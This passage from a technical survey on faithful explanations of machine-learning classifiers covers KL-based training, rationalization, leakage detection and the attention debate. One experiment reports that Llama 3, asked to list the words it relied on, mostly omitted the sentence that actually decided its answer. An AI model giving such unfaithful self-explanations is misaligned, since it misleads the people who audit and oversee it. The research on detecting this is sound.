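where p is the probability of the first class. The term therefore penalises the squared weights of the features that already had low gradients. A feature that starts slightly behind falls further behind.

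Training with the KL loss can change which features a model uses without changing its predictions on real data. Suppose a bank's data contain each applicant's income in both pounds and euros, rescaled so that the two figures are equal. A model with the logit 1.1 × pounds + 0.9 × euros gives every real applicant the same score as one with the logit 2 × pounds. Only the second model has a KL of zero when the euro figure is masked, so training moves the first model towards it. The explanation "the model uses only the figure in pounds" is wrong for the first model but correct for the second.

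Ismail and colleagues tested the method on images, text and time series. On MNIST, accuracy fell faster when they removed the highest-scoring pixels from the retrained network, whichever saliency method had produced the scores. For text they used ERASER, a benchmark of explanations for text classifiers, and averaged the scores over selections of 1 to 50 per cent of the words. These are the results for plain gradients, where higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better:

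| Task | Comprehensiveness: ordinary | Guided | Random words | Sufficiency: ordinary | Guided | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.058 | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

Retraining clearly improved the results on film reviews. The rise in comprehensiveness from 0.200 to 0.240 is more persuasive than the gain in sufficiency, because the KL term trains for something close to sufficiency but the loss doesn't directly reward comprehensiveness. On the other two tasks, randomly chosen words were more sufficient than the words with the highest gradients, both before and after retraining.

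The time-series results depend on the architecture. Ismail and colleagues planted informative features in ten artificial datasets and measured how precisely each saliency method found them, relative to random scores. For a convolutional network with plain gradients, the training method raised the margin over random from 0.106 to 0.168. For a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, it lowered precision with five of the six saliency methods. Training also takes longer (about 155 minutes instead of 47 for a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs), and each batch needs twice the memory.

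Some later methods give the saliency map a target to match. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained 224 chest X-ray classifiers with different losses and weights so that their maps would fall inside boxes drawn by radiologists. The maps moved towards the boxes, with little drop in accuracy. But a box records where a doctor would look, so such a loss trains for plausibility. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that poor targets can make a classifier worse. Its method, ALIGN, instead learns the targets by alternately training a masking network and the classifier. The paper reports better accuracy than six rival methods on two image benchmarks, including on kinds of images absent from training, and better sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

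### Classifiers that see only their explanation

Saliency guided training still lets the classifier use the whole input. RNP, a stricter design from 2016, makes predictions from the explanation alone. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes its selector and evaluator as training together to predict the label. The evaluator receives only the words the selector keeps, though the dropped words can still influence what the selector picks.

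Joint training of the selector and evaluator can get stuck, a problem that *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls interlocking. The paper gives an example with two sentences, the first more informative than the second. The loss is 1 when the selector picks the first sentence and the evaluator has learned to use it, and 2 when both use the second. Once both use the second, switching only the selector raises the loss to 10 and switching only the evaluator raises it to 20, so neither switches.

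They also prove that the objective itself causes this problem. For a fixed evaluator, the expected loss is an average of the losses for each possible selection, weighted by the selector's probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. If each selector is paired with its best evaluator, the loss becomes the minimum of many linear functions, which is concave. A concave function has its minima at the corners, where the selector always makes the same choice, and the selector can get stuck at a bad corner.

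A2R adds a second predictor that reads the whole text, weighted by the selector's attention. The same attention determines which words or sentences the evaluator sees. The evaluator and the second predictor each have their own classification loss, and a Jensen–Shannon term pulls their outputs together. The selector receives gradients from the second predictor but not from the evaluator. After training, only the selector and evaluator remain.

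Yu and colleagues tested A2R on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, aroma and palate. They scored selections by F1, which combines precision and recall, against the words that people had marked as relevant. F1 rose from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma, and stayed level for appearance, where they had seen no severe interlocking. To provoke interlocking, they put a punctuation mark that hinted at the label before each review's first sentence. With the strongest hint, RNP chose the first sentence in every palate review and scored 0.6, while A2R chose it in 29.6 per cent and scored 43.5. After 20 rounds of training the evaluator on first sentences only, A2R failed too, scoring 0.6 on palate, the same as RNP. Removing the Jensen–Shannon term did not help, so the evaluator may have been too confident to learn.

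*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses KL divergence as a test of conditional independence. If the selected words X_S contain everything in the text X that determines the label Y, then Y is independent of the remaining words given X_S. This means P(Y|X) = P(Y|X_S), which holds exactly when the KL divergence between the two distributions is zero. The paper's method, MCD, therefore trains the selector to minimise that divergence.

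MCD's target is less new than it appears, because with exact probabilities MCD and RNP have the same best selection. This follows from the mutual-information identity, which shows that the selection with the lowest expected KL keeps the most information about the label. The identity also holds for selections that vary with the input, provided X_S stands for the masked text with its gaps. Any gain must therefore come from how training proceeds. MCD's evaluator also learns from full texts, so it can use words that the selector has not yet selected, which should reduce interlocking.

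The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, report much higher scores for RNP than the MCD paper, which copied its figures from earlier work. These are F1 scores with about a tenth of the words selected:

| Aspect | RNP, 2023 paper | RNP, 2024 paper | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 23.6 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
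| Aroma | 37.6 | 43.5 | 65.8 |
| Palate | 24.0 | 52.4 | 53.1 |

MCD's lead on palate shrinks from 29 points to less than one. Its lead on aroma remains large, but RNP's aroma score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 21.7. Replacing KL with Jensen–Shannon divergence raised MCD's scores for appearance and palate but lowered its score for aroma. Most of these experiments use small recurrent networks. With BERT, a larger pretrained model, MCD scored 87.1 on appearance in an easier version of the data, compared with 14.7 for RNP. However, its inventors warn that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to the training settings.

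The 2024 paper also criticises MCD for giving partial credit to words that merely correlate with the label. A toy model from the MCD paper makes this concrete. Good beers tend to both smell and taste good, and the label depends only on the smell. The smell predicts the label 90 per cent of the time and the taste 75.6 per cent. The new method, MRD, trains the selector to maximise the KL between the full prediction and a prediction from the words left over. In nats, the two criteria come out as follows:

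| What the selector shows | KL using the selection (MCD, lower is better) | KL using the rest (MRD, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0 | 0.231 |
| Taste | 0.231 | 0 |
| Irrelevant words | 0.368 | 0 |

MCD scores words about taste better than irrelevant words, so a selector may drift towards taste and stop there. MRD scores the two the same. It beat MCD by 10.4 points on palate at the setting above, and by smaller margins elsewhere. MRD in effect trains for comprehensiveness and MCD for sufficiency, so redundant words cause the opposite problem for MRD. In the review with both "superb" and "excellent", MRD doesn't reward the selector until it picks both.

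More recent papers question the joint game. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that the selector can create a false correlation between words and labels that were unrelated in the original data. They use an attack to find such correlations and train the evaluator not to learn them. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) chooses words by whether the network's weights can use them, rather than by whether they reproduce the prediction.

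### When both predictions can move

All these methods have to deal with the fact that, when training can change both p and q, the divergence falls if the explanation improves and also if the prediction moves towards a poor explanation. Suppose nine in ten reviews of a certain kind are positive, so a good classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9. The explanation for these reviews carries no information, and q stays at 0.5. Minimising the cross-entropy with the labels plus λ·KL(p‖q) then gives:

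| λ | Probability of "positive" | Remaining KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.368 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.324 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.003 |

At λ = 1 the KL has fallen by three quarters, but only because the classifier has become less certain, and the explanation is as useless as before.

The task loss limits this kind of drift, because each step away from 0.9 raises the cross-entropy. LKDA's accuracy figures are good evidence that its hybrids did not collapse into giving every input the same probabilities. But when several models predict equally well, as with the two incomes, the task loss gives no reason to prefer one over another.

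A stop-gradient on p blocks the drift directly. In the example, p stays at 0.9 and the KL of 0.368 remains as a sign that the explanation is poor. The methods differ in what they allow the divergence to change:

| Method | Divergence | What its gradient changes |
|---|---|---|
| LKDA | Jensen–Shannon | Every parameter |
| Saliency guided training | Forward KL | The whole classifier |
| A2R | Jensen–Shannon | Both predictors and the selector |
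| MCD | Forward KL | The selector only |

MCD alternates between two updates. The first trains the evaluator on the labels, once with the full text and once with the selected words, and a stop-gradient keeps this loss from reaching the selector. The second freezes the evaluator and changes only the selector to reduce the KL, so this loss can't change how the evaluator predicts from either input. The selected words still have some influence on the full-text prediction p, because the same evaluator makes both predictions and its training on the selected words in one round affects p in the next.

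With a stop-gradient on p, LKDA would train the graph encoder to imitate the full model, but the full model could keep relying on its text encoder. The divergence would change p only through the weights that the two predictions share. If the aim is to make a model depend on its explanation, the divergence has to be able to change p directly. The safeguard then has to come from outside the divergence, through the task loss and tests such as node removal.

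### A more transparent model, or a different one

Retraining can be seen as making the model more transparent. On this view, the changes in its predictions are intended, and they do no harm if accuracy holds up. Users of LKDA's GreaseLM will get the retrained version, which answers more OpenBookQA questions correctly and does depend on its graph, so what the old version relied on has no practical importance for them.

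An auditor who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan last year can't find out from a retrained version, because that is a different model. QA-GNN's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by 9.6 points, so at least 9.6 per cent of its answers changed. Answers can also change when accuracy barely does. On the CommonsenseQA development set, QA-GNN scored 76.1 per cent before LKDA and 76.3 after, but the two versions could disagree on as many as 47.6 per cent of the questions if they made their mistakes on different ones. Zhai and Zubiaga do not report how often the two versions agree. They use "original model" to mean the full hybrid during LKDA training, not the hybrid before it.

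Liu, Deng and colleagues accept the auditor's point for their own field. They write that RNP explains the connection between a text and its label, and was never meant to explain the output of a particular model. That aim is reasonable, but the resulting explanation is a claim about the data. A good F1 score supports that claim but doesn't show how an existing classifier works.

A designer who wants some of both could add a loss term that keeps the new model's predictions close to those of the old model, which stays fixed. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) does something similar, using KL terms to train a student to match a teacher's word selections and class probabilities. The remaining divergence between the old and new models would at least measure how far the predictions moved on each input, and an auditor could set aside the explanations of any answer that changed.

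## Can an explanation give away the answer without giving the reasons?

An evaluator can use both the values of the chosen features and which features the selector chose. The choice alone can make q match p. Suppose a classifier reads handwritten digits, and the first ten pixels, numbered 0 to 9, are black in every image. A selector could compute the class and show pixel k whenever the class is k. An evaluator trained alongside it would learn that pixel 3 stands for "3" and pixel 8 for "8". If the classifier is certain of every answer, q equals p and the KL divergence is zero, although the evaluator doesn't use the pixel's value.

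An explanation that gives away the answer without giving the reasons is called leakage. An evaluator that used one black pixel only as evidence about the image's content would give all ten digits nearly equal probabilities. Its forward KL from a confident model prediction would be about ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Switching to another divergence wouldn't expose leakage, since every divergence is zero when the evaluator's prediction q equals the model's prediction p.

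Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a medical example in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. A method meant to explain why a patient probably has bacterial pneumonia or a cold shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Neither fact bears on the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which fact is shown.

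### What the choice of features adds

The mutual-information argument for fitting explanations to a fixed model assumed the same features for every input. When a selector picks a set S for each input, two different predictions are possible from the same explanation. One is p(Y|X_S), the average of the model's predictions over all inputs that share the visible values. The other is p(Y|S, X_S), the average over only those inputs for which the selector would also have made this choice. The expected divergence then splits into two parts:

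E[ KL(p(Y|X)‖p(Y|X_S)) ] = E[ KL(p(Y|X)‖p(Y|S, X_S)) ] + E[ KL(p(Y|S, X_S)‖p(Y|X_S)) ].

The first term on the right is the information that the explanation leaves out even for an evaluator that accounts for how the selector chooses features. The second is the information that the choice of features adds to their values. If the set of features is fixed, the second term is zero and the equation reduces to the earlier identity. In the digit example, the first term is zero and the second is 2.3 nats.

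An evaluator trained on the selector's own choices learns p(Y|S, X_S), so its loss measures only the first part. L2X, INVASE, A2R and MCD all train their evaluators this way, so any of them can give a low KL even when the values of the selected features carry no information about the prediction.

Puli and colleagues call this encoding and define it as a conditional dependence. An explanation encodes if, with the visible values held fixed, the label still depends on whether the selector would choose that set of inputs. This definition corresponds exactly to the second part of the sum, which is zero only when no such dependence exists.

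### One feature can be enough

Jethani and colleagues proved two results about selectors and evaluators that train together. Their Lemma 1 concerns labels that the input fully determines. If the classes don't outnumber the features and the loss penalizes each feature shown, the best solution shows at most one feature per input. With D features, there are D ways to show exactly one, so the selector can use a different feature to signal each of up to D classes. Showing more features increases the penalty and cannot improve a perfect prediction. The sparsity penalty, meant to stop the selector from showing everything, therefore favors this code.

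Uncertain predictions need more signals, but a selector can still produce them with very few pixels. There are 785 ways to show at most one of 784 pixels, and 307,721 ways to show at most two. Each pattern can stand for a different set of class probabilities. In a two-class problem, 785 patterns can convey any probability to within 0.0007. Requiring the explanation to reproduce the whole distribution instead of just the top class therefore gives little protection against leakage.

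Lemma 2 describes a less obvious failure, in which every feature shown is relevant but an important one is missing. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is abnormal, the next step is to look at a heart scan. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin matters for every patient, but only by determining which other feature matters.

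The lemma assumes that the label comes from a decision tree with a different set of features at each leaf. One selector could show the leaf's features and the features that led to that leaf, while another could show only the leaf's features. Both allow perfect prediction, because the evaluator can tell from the set of features shown which branch the input took. The second selector has the lower loss because it shows fewer features, so the explanation leaves out troponin, one of the features that led to the leaf.

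The artificial datasets in which the eleventh feature determines which formula applies have this structure. Across the three branching datasets, L2X selected that feature for between 24 and 62 per cent of inputs and INVASE for between 38 and 47 per cent. According to the lemma, both rates should be zero. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X's fixed quota of features, which sometimes left room for an extra one.

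### Training the evaluator on random masks

Jethani and colleagues expose leakage with EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on random masks. Because these masks don't depend on the input, they carry no information about the label, so EVAL-X estimates p(Y|X_S). A new evaluator trained on the selector's choices would not expose the leakage, because it would learn the same code again.

The table shows accuracy on MNIST digits, first with each method's own evaluator and then with EVAL-X. REAL-X trains its selector against an evaluator of the same kind as EVAL-X. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains its selector and evaluator together.

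| Method | Own evaluator | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single pixel comes almost entirely from leakage. Of the 10,000 test images, 1,135 show a 1, so a classifier that always answered "1" would do as well as EVAL-X did with L2X's pixels. BASE-X signalled some 1s and 7s by showing a few pixels or none. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is good evidence that the repair works, because they differ mainly in how they train the evaluator.

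The INVASE row is harder to interpret because, as Jethani and colleagues note, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit. A set that never changed could not leak anything, so some of the fall to 50.3 per cent may come from EVAL-X, which is seldom trained on small selections. The researchers checked EVAL-X against a separate model for each subset, but on data with 11 features, which have only 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X underestimated the AUROC, a measure of ranking quality that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, by at most 0.027. With 784 pixels there are about 10²³⁶ subsets, so the check is weak evidence of EVAL-X's accuracy there.

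A network that saw whole chest X-rays distinguished enlarged hearts from normal ones with 78.0 per cent accuracy. L2X's accuracy was 75.0 per cent with its own evaluator and 54.0 per cent with EVAL-X. For BASE-X, the figures were 74.3 and 51.7 per cent. With 300 test images, neither EVAL-X figure is clearly better than guessing. The two radiologists who preferred REAL-X's selections gave L2X's an average rank of 3.57 out of 4, the worst of the four methods, although L2X's accuracy with its own evaluator was close to that of the full network. INVASE's average rank was 2.85.

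REAL-X also did well on the branching data, where Jethani and colleagues knew the relevant features. It showed the eleventh feature for every input in all three datasets. However, 10.7 per cent of the features it showed on Syn4 were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE. When each method was scored with its own evaluator, REAL-X also had a slightly lower AUROC than INVASE, at 0.782 against 0.803. Under EVAL-X, REAL-X scored higher, at 0.774 against 0.740, so INVASE's advantage came from information it had not shown.

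### When the explanation has to be short

With a separately trained evaluator, the loss includes both parts of the sum. If the KL is zero, both parts are zero and the explanation doesn't leak. This is in essence how Puli and colleagues prove that the best possible EVAL-X score rules out encoding. But if the explanation has to be short, a KL of zero may be unreachable. The selector is then trained to minimize the total, and the explanation that does so may leak.

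They show this with three independent coin flips, a, b and c. When c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and when c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. Here c plays the part of troponin. The expected forward KL works out as follows, in nats:

| What the selector shows | Evaluator trained with the selector | Evaluator trained on random masks |
|---|---|---|
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 0 | 0.116 |
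| Always a | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Always c | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| c, and also a or b as in the first row | 0 | 0 |

The selection in the first row leaks information, because the choice between a and b reveals c. Training the evaluator on random masks raises the selection's KL from zero to 0.116, but that is still the lowest value any single feature can achieve. A selector limited to one feature will therefore leave out c even with an evaluator trained this way.

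The limit on length also explains why REAL-X selected the branching feature in one set of experiments and omitted it in another. Adding c to the first row reduces the loss by 0.116 nats before the penalty of λ per feature, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is below 0.116. Jethani and colleagues chose penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 to maximise accuracy, and their selector could show several features. Puli and colleagues used similar data with five features and restricted REAL-X to showing one. It then matched the leaking rule in the first row on at least 80 per cent of inputs.

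Testing the leftover features doesn't catch this kind of leakage either. When c = 1, hiding a leaves only b and c, which carry no information about the label. ROAR, which retrains a model on the remaining features, therefore gives the leaking explanation its best possible score. The MRD criterion also rewards explanations that leave nothing useful behind, so it would miss this leakage too.

STRIPE-X, the test that Puli and colleagues propose, starts from the EVAL-X score, which is the average log-probability of the correct label. It then subtracts α times the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the visible values. In the coin example, the leaking explanation has an EVAL-X score of −0.44, compared with −0.61 for always showing a and −0.69 for always showing c. Its mutual information is 0.10 nats. With α = 20, the weight they use throughout, its score falls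 to −2.48, which correctly ranks it below the other two.

They tested this on images made of four patches, with two colours on the left and two photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The colour determines which photograph supplies the label.

| What the explanation shows | Leaks | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph it points to | no | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
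| Only the photograph the colour points to | yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| One patch chosen to suit the prediction | yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks two leaking explanations above the fixed photograph, while STRIPE-X ranks all three below it. So STRIPE-X works on data where the right answer is known, at least for leaks of this size. REAL-X, limited to one patch, produced the explanation in the third row for every image. The theorem behind STRIPE-X is weaker than the term "strong detector" suggests. For each leaking explanation, some α is large enough to rank it below the non-leaking ones, but that α depends on the explanation, so at any fixed α, one that leaks very little can still rank above them. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that when α is large, any error in estimating the penalty counts heavily against non-leaking explanations.

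Another experiment tested for leakage in explanations by Llama 3, a language model. Each review had the form "My day was … and the movie was …", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt told Llama 3 to predict the sentiment and list every word it had relied on. For more than 70 per cent of the reviews, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective that was. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 that any leak-free explanation should reach.

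*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily a selection can pass EVAL-X. The method uses only the classifier's label for a film review, and picks words from the review by how strongly each is associated with that label in general. With ten words per review, EVAL-X recovered the label 83.7 per cent of the time, which was high enough that the method was not flagged as leaking. EVAL-X can recover the label in this case because the selected words themselves carry information about it. But if a mostly favourable review gets the label "negative", the method can still pick a word like "terrible", whether or not that word describes the film or influenced the classifier.

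### Selecting without reading the hidden features

A stricter approach restricts what the selector can read. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. Label leakage is close to what Puli and colleagues call encoding. Feature leakage occurs when the choice of features reveals information about the values of hidden features. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows. To prove that a selector leaks, it is therefore enough to find two inputs that agree on the features shown for the first, but for which the selector has different probabilities of showing exactly those features.

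Their method, SUWR, satisfies the condition by revealing features in stages:

1. It starts with every feature hidden and picks the first one without knowing anything about the input.
2. At each later stage, one network decides from the visible values whether to stop. If it continues, another picks what to reveal next from the same values.
3. It never hides a feature again once it has revealed it.
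4. When it stops, the evaluator predicts from the visible features.

On the branching data, SUWR learns to reveal the eleventh feature first and then the features of the relevant formula, so the final selection depends only on values the user can see.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods for leaks by building a problem with ten binary features and computing the best accuracy any leak-free selector could reach with a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, which selects and predicts within a single model, all beat that limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, which is impossible from their values alone. SUWR stayed within the limit and came close to it. Beating the limit is strong evidence that a method leaks, because the limit is computed from the problem itself and doesn't depend on a second trained evaluator.

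For data with separate training and test sets, the best comparison is Syn4, which both groups used. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Experiment by | Eleventh feature shown | Relevant features found | Shown features that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Jethani and colleagues | 24.3 | 78.5 | 22.0 |
| L2X | Oosterhuis and colleagues | 56.5 | 79.2 | 34.7 |
| INVASE | Jethani and colleagues | 41.1 | 80.6 | 1.3 |
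| INVASE | Oosterhuis and colleagues | 56 | 91 | 10.2 |
| REAL-X | Jethani and colleagues | 100 | 98.4 | 10.7 |
| REAL-X | Oosterhuis and colleagues | 100 | 99.9 | 41.9 |
| SUWR | Oosterhuis and colleagues | 100 | 98.0 | 20.0 |

In both experiments, REAL-X recovers the eleventh feature, while L2X and INVASE often hide it. But the share of irrelevant features among those that REAL-X shows is about four times as high in the second experiment as in the first, so SUWR's advantage over REAL-X on that measure may depend on the settings. SUWR also had a higher AUROC than REAL-X (0.810 against 0.748), which Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute to leaking methods having more ways to overfit.

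To guarantee that nothing leaks, SUWR chooses its first feature without seeing any of the input. If it may show only one feature and the features can occur in any combination, it therefore can't tailor the explanation to the input. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that no leak-free selector can do better under these conditions. Revealing features one at a time is also slow for large inputs, so on images of clothing they had to reveal blocks of nine pixels.

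The condition may be stricter than users need. Suppose a picture has two halves, and the label is "dog" if either half contains a dog. A selector shows the left half if it contains a dog, the right half if only that one does, and both halves otherwise. Showing the right half alone reveals that there is no dog on the left, so this is feature leakage. But the visible dog already determines the label, and the choice of half adds no information about it, so the explanation doesn't encode by the definition of Puli and colleagues. This case is a counterexample to the argument by Oosterhuis and colleagues that feature leakage implies label leakage whenever features and labels are correlated. A method like SUWR that began with the left half would have to leave it visible even when it contained no dog, though most people would probably find the right half alone a good explanation.

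### Features that matter only through a threshold

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extends the problem to what it calls switch features, which affect the label only through which side of a threshold they fall on. These include the branching features of Lemma 2, but a switch can also set the label directly. In one example, a kiosk sells ice cream when the temperature is at least 25 degrees and sells none when it is colder. A selector can hide the temperature on every warm day by setting it to zero, and the evaluator learns that zero means "warm". If half the days are warm, half the predictions have empty explanations, but all the predictions are still correct.

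The Hide&Seek paper traces the problem to the value that replaces a hidden feature. A constant such as zero marks the feature as hidden, and the evaluator can learn to use that mark. Hide&Seek instead fills the gap with a random draw from the feature's values in the data, so a hidden temperature looks like any other temperature. It can also replace a feature partially. If the mask value is m, the evaluator receives m times the real value plus 1 − m times the random one. This makes the whole system differentiable, so the selector and evaluator can train together without the sampling methods that slow down INVASE. Training starts with almost no sparsity penalty and increases it with the square of the elapsed time, so that the evaluator learns to predict before the selector is pushed to select fewer features.

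Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, which contradicts both Puli and colleagues and Oosterhuis and colleagues. The disagreement is partly over what "leakage" means. REAL-X prevents the evaluator from learning a private code, which is the failure that concerns Ellinson and colleagues, but it doesn't prevent the selector from using hidden features to decide what to show.

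Random fillers make a code harder to learn but don't rule it out. Hide&Seek draws a replacement for each hidden feature separately, which breaks the links between features. In the bank's data with income in both pounds and euros, a hidden euro figure would be replaced with another applicant's, which would almost never match the figure in pounds, so the evaluator could detect that something was hidden. Ellinson and colleagues recognise this possibility but think it much harder to exploit than a constant. They report no leakage in their experiments, which include data with known relevant features and strong correlations.

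They also write that leakage would be impossible if the fillers came from the correct distribution given the visible values. Such fillers would hide the mask, but a selector can also signal the label through the visible values. Suppose the input includes 100 coin flips that have nothing to do with the label. The selector shows 20 heads for a positive label and 20 tails for a negative one. Fair random flips replace the other 80, as the correct distribution requires. The evaluator then receives about 60 heads for a positive label and 40 for a negative one, so it can predict the label with more than 98 per cent accuracy by checking whether heads are in the majority. Under a sparsity penalty, showing 20 features raises the loss, so a selector would do this only when the real reasons took even more features to show.

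## Do equal outputs show equal reasoning?

Even an explanation without leakage can name features that the model never used. An explanation is faithful if the model reached its output because of what the explanation shows. Matching outputs on ordinary inputs can't establish this when something else in the data is correlated with the real cause.

### Two features that always agree

In the bank's data, the two rescaled income figures are always equal. The model uses only the figure in pounds and the explanation names the figure in euros, yet with a trained evaluator the KL divergence is zero for every applicant. Collecting data on more applicants of the same kind would not change this.

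Now take an applicant for whom both predictions are (0.9, 0.1) and change the figure in pounds alone. The model's prediction moves to (0.1, 0.9), while the explanation-based prediction stays where it was:

KL(p‖q) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) = 0.8 ln 9 = 1.76 nats.

A few exceptions in the data would not help much. If the two figures diverged like this for one applicant in a hundred, the average KL would be only 0.018 nats, about half the penalty for predicting (0.8, 0.2) when the model predicts (0.9, 0.1).

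A combination that has never occurred could still do harm later. If the exchange rate moves, the two figures diverge for everyone, and a bank that trusted the explanation would monitor the wrong column. Zhai and Zubiaga cite a similar worry in arguing for retraining hybrids. The guarantee in *FACE* doesn't address it because it covers only outputs.

### Similar predictions from different attention

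Attention weights can help measure how much a model's outputs constrain its internal workings. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace searched trained text classifiers for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own on each input but left the prediction almost unchanged. They found very different weights for many inputs, and argued that these could be seen as equally plausible explanations of the same output.

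Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this search has too much freedom, because it sets the attention weights separately for each input, whether or not any trained network would produce them. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, so the search can adjust about 179 numbers to preserve a single probability. They therefore trained a complete second network, using the loss that rewards similar predictions and penalises similar attention, so that one set of parameters had to produce the predictions and attention for every input.

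The table compares this network with a control trained only to copy the predictions. Diabetes and Anemia are diagnosis tasks on hospital records, and SST consists of sentences from film reviews. Attention gaps are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which can't exceed 0.693.

| Dataset | Prediction gap (TVD): control | Attention pushed away | Attention gap: control | Attention pushed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
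| Diabetes | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.098 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.075 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.405 |

Except on Anemia, most of the prediction gap existed before training pushed the attention away, so moving the attention added very little to it. The classifiers with moved attention were also about as accurate as the originals. On Diabetes, though, an attention gap of 0.646 lowered the F1 score from about 0.78 to 0.69, while on IMDb a gap of 0.615 left it at 0.905.

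Some of this freedom exists because the attention layer contributes little. When Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced it with equal weights, F1 fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. They dropped two news datasets from the experiment because equal weights did almost as well there as trained ones. They also retrained the ordinary model with eight random seeds, and changing the seed alone considerably changed the attention for the negative cases in Diabetes.

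They then tested whether the alternative weights were useful elsewhere. A simpler network, which reads each word without its neighbours, had to combine the words using weights supplied from outside. These are its F1 scores:

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
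| From the model with attention pushed away | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training gives attention weights real information about which words predict the label. That seems right, but the result is weaker evidence that attention is faithful. Attention in the full model weights hidden states, which already contain information about neighbouring words. The second model might get information about "brilliant" from the hidden state of the word after it. Its attention would then correctly show which hidden state it used, but would be useless to a network that processes each word in isolation. Wiegreffe and Pinter also made the attention diverge more in this test than in the first table's models, so the test may understate how good the milder alternatives are.

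The two networks produce nearly the same outputs but attend to different places, so the experiment is evidence against inferring the same internal workings from the same outputs. It doesn't show that attention is unfaithful, because the second network's attention map describes the second network, and the first network's map could still be accurate about the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue more generally that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the one provided false.

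Later papers disagree about how much attention can vary while predictions stay the same. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that copying each prediction, mistakes included, steers the second network towards the same patterns in the data, so the experiment may understate how much attention can differ. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to find alternative attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A two-class prediction is a single number, which many sets of weights can reproduce, while choosing an answer from a long text may leave fewer alternatives. Matching a richer output probably constrains the internal workings more, but one training method's failure to find an alternative doesn't prove that none exists.

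### Subgraphs that preserve the prediction for other reasons

The problem also affects explanations of a single fixed model. A graph neural network reads items joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and the usual explanation is a small subgraph from which the network makes the same prediction. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2022) shows that these explanations can be unstable, using a film review that doubts *Sweet Home Alabama* will win any Academy Awards but expects it to "definitely win some hearts". The network labels the review positive, and GNNExplainer, a standard method, explained the label with "definitely win some hearts" in one run and "win academy awards" in another. The second phrase comes from the negative half of the sentence and reads as praise only because the negation is missing.

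They identify two ways in which a subgraph can preserve the prediction without explaining it. The subgraph may be so unlike the training data that the network's output is unreliable, a problem similar to the one with masked images. Or the network may use different evidence in the subgraph than it used in the full graph and reach the same label by coincidence.

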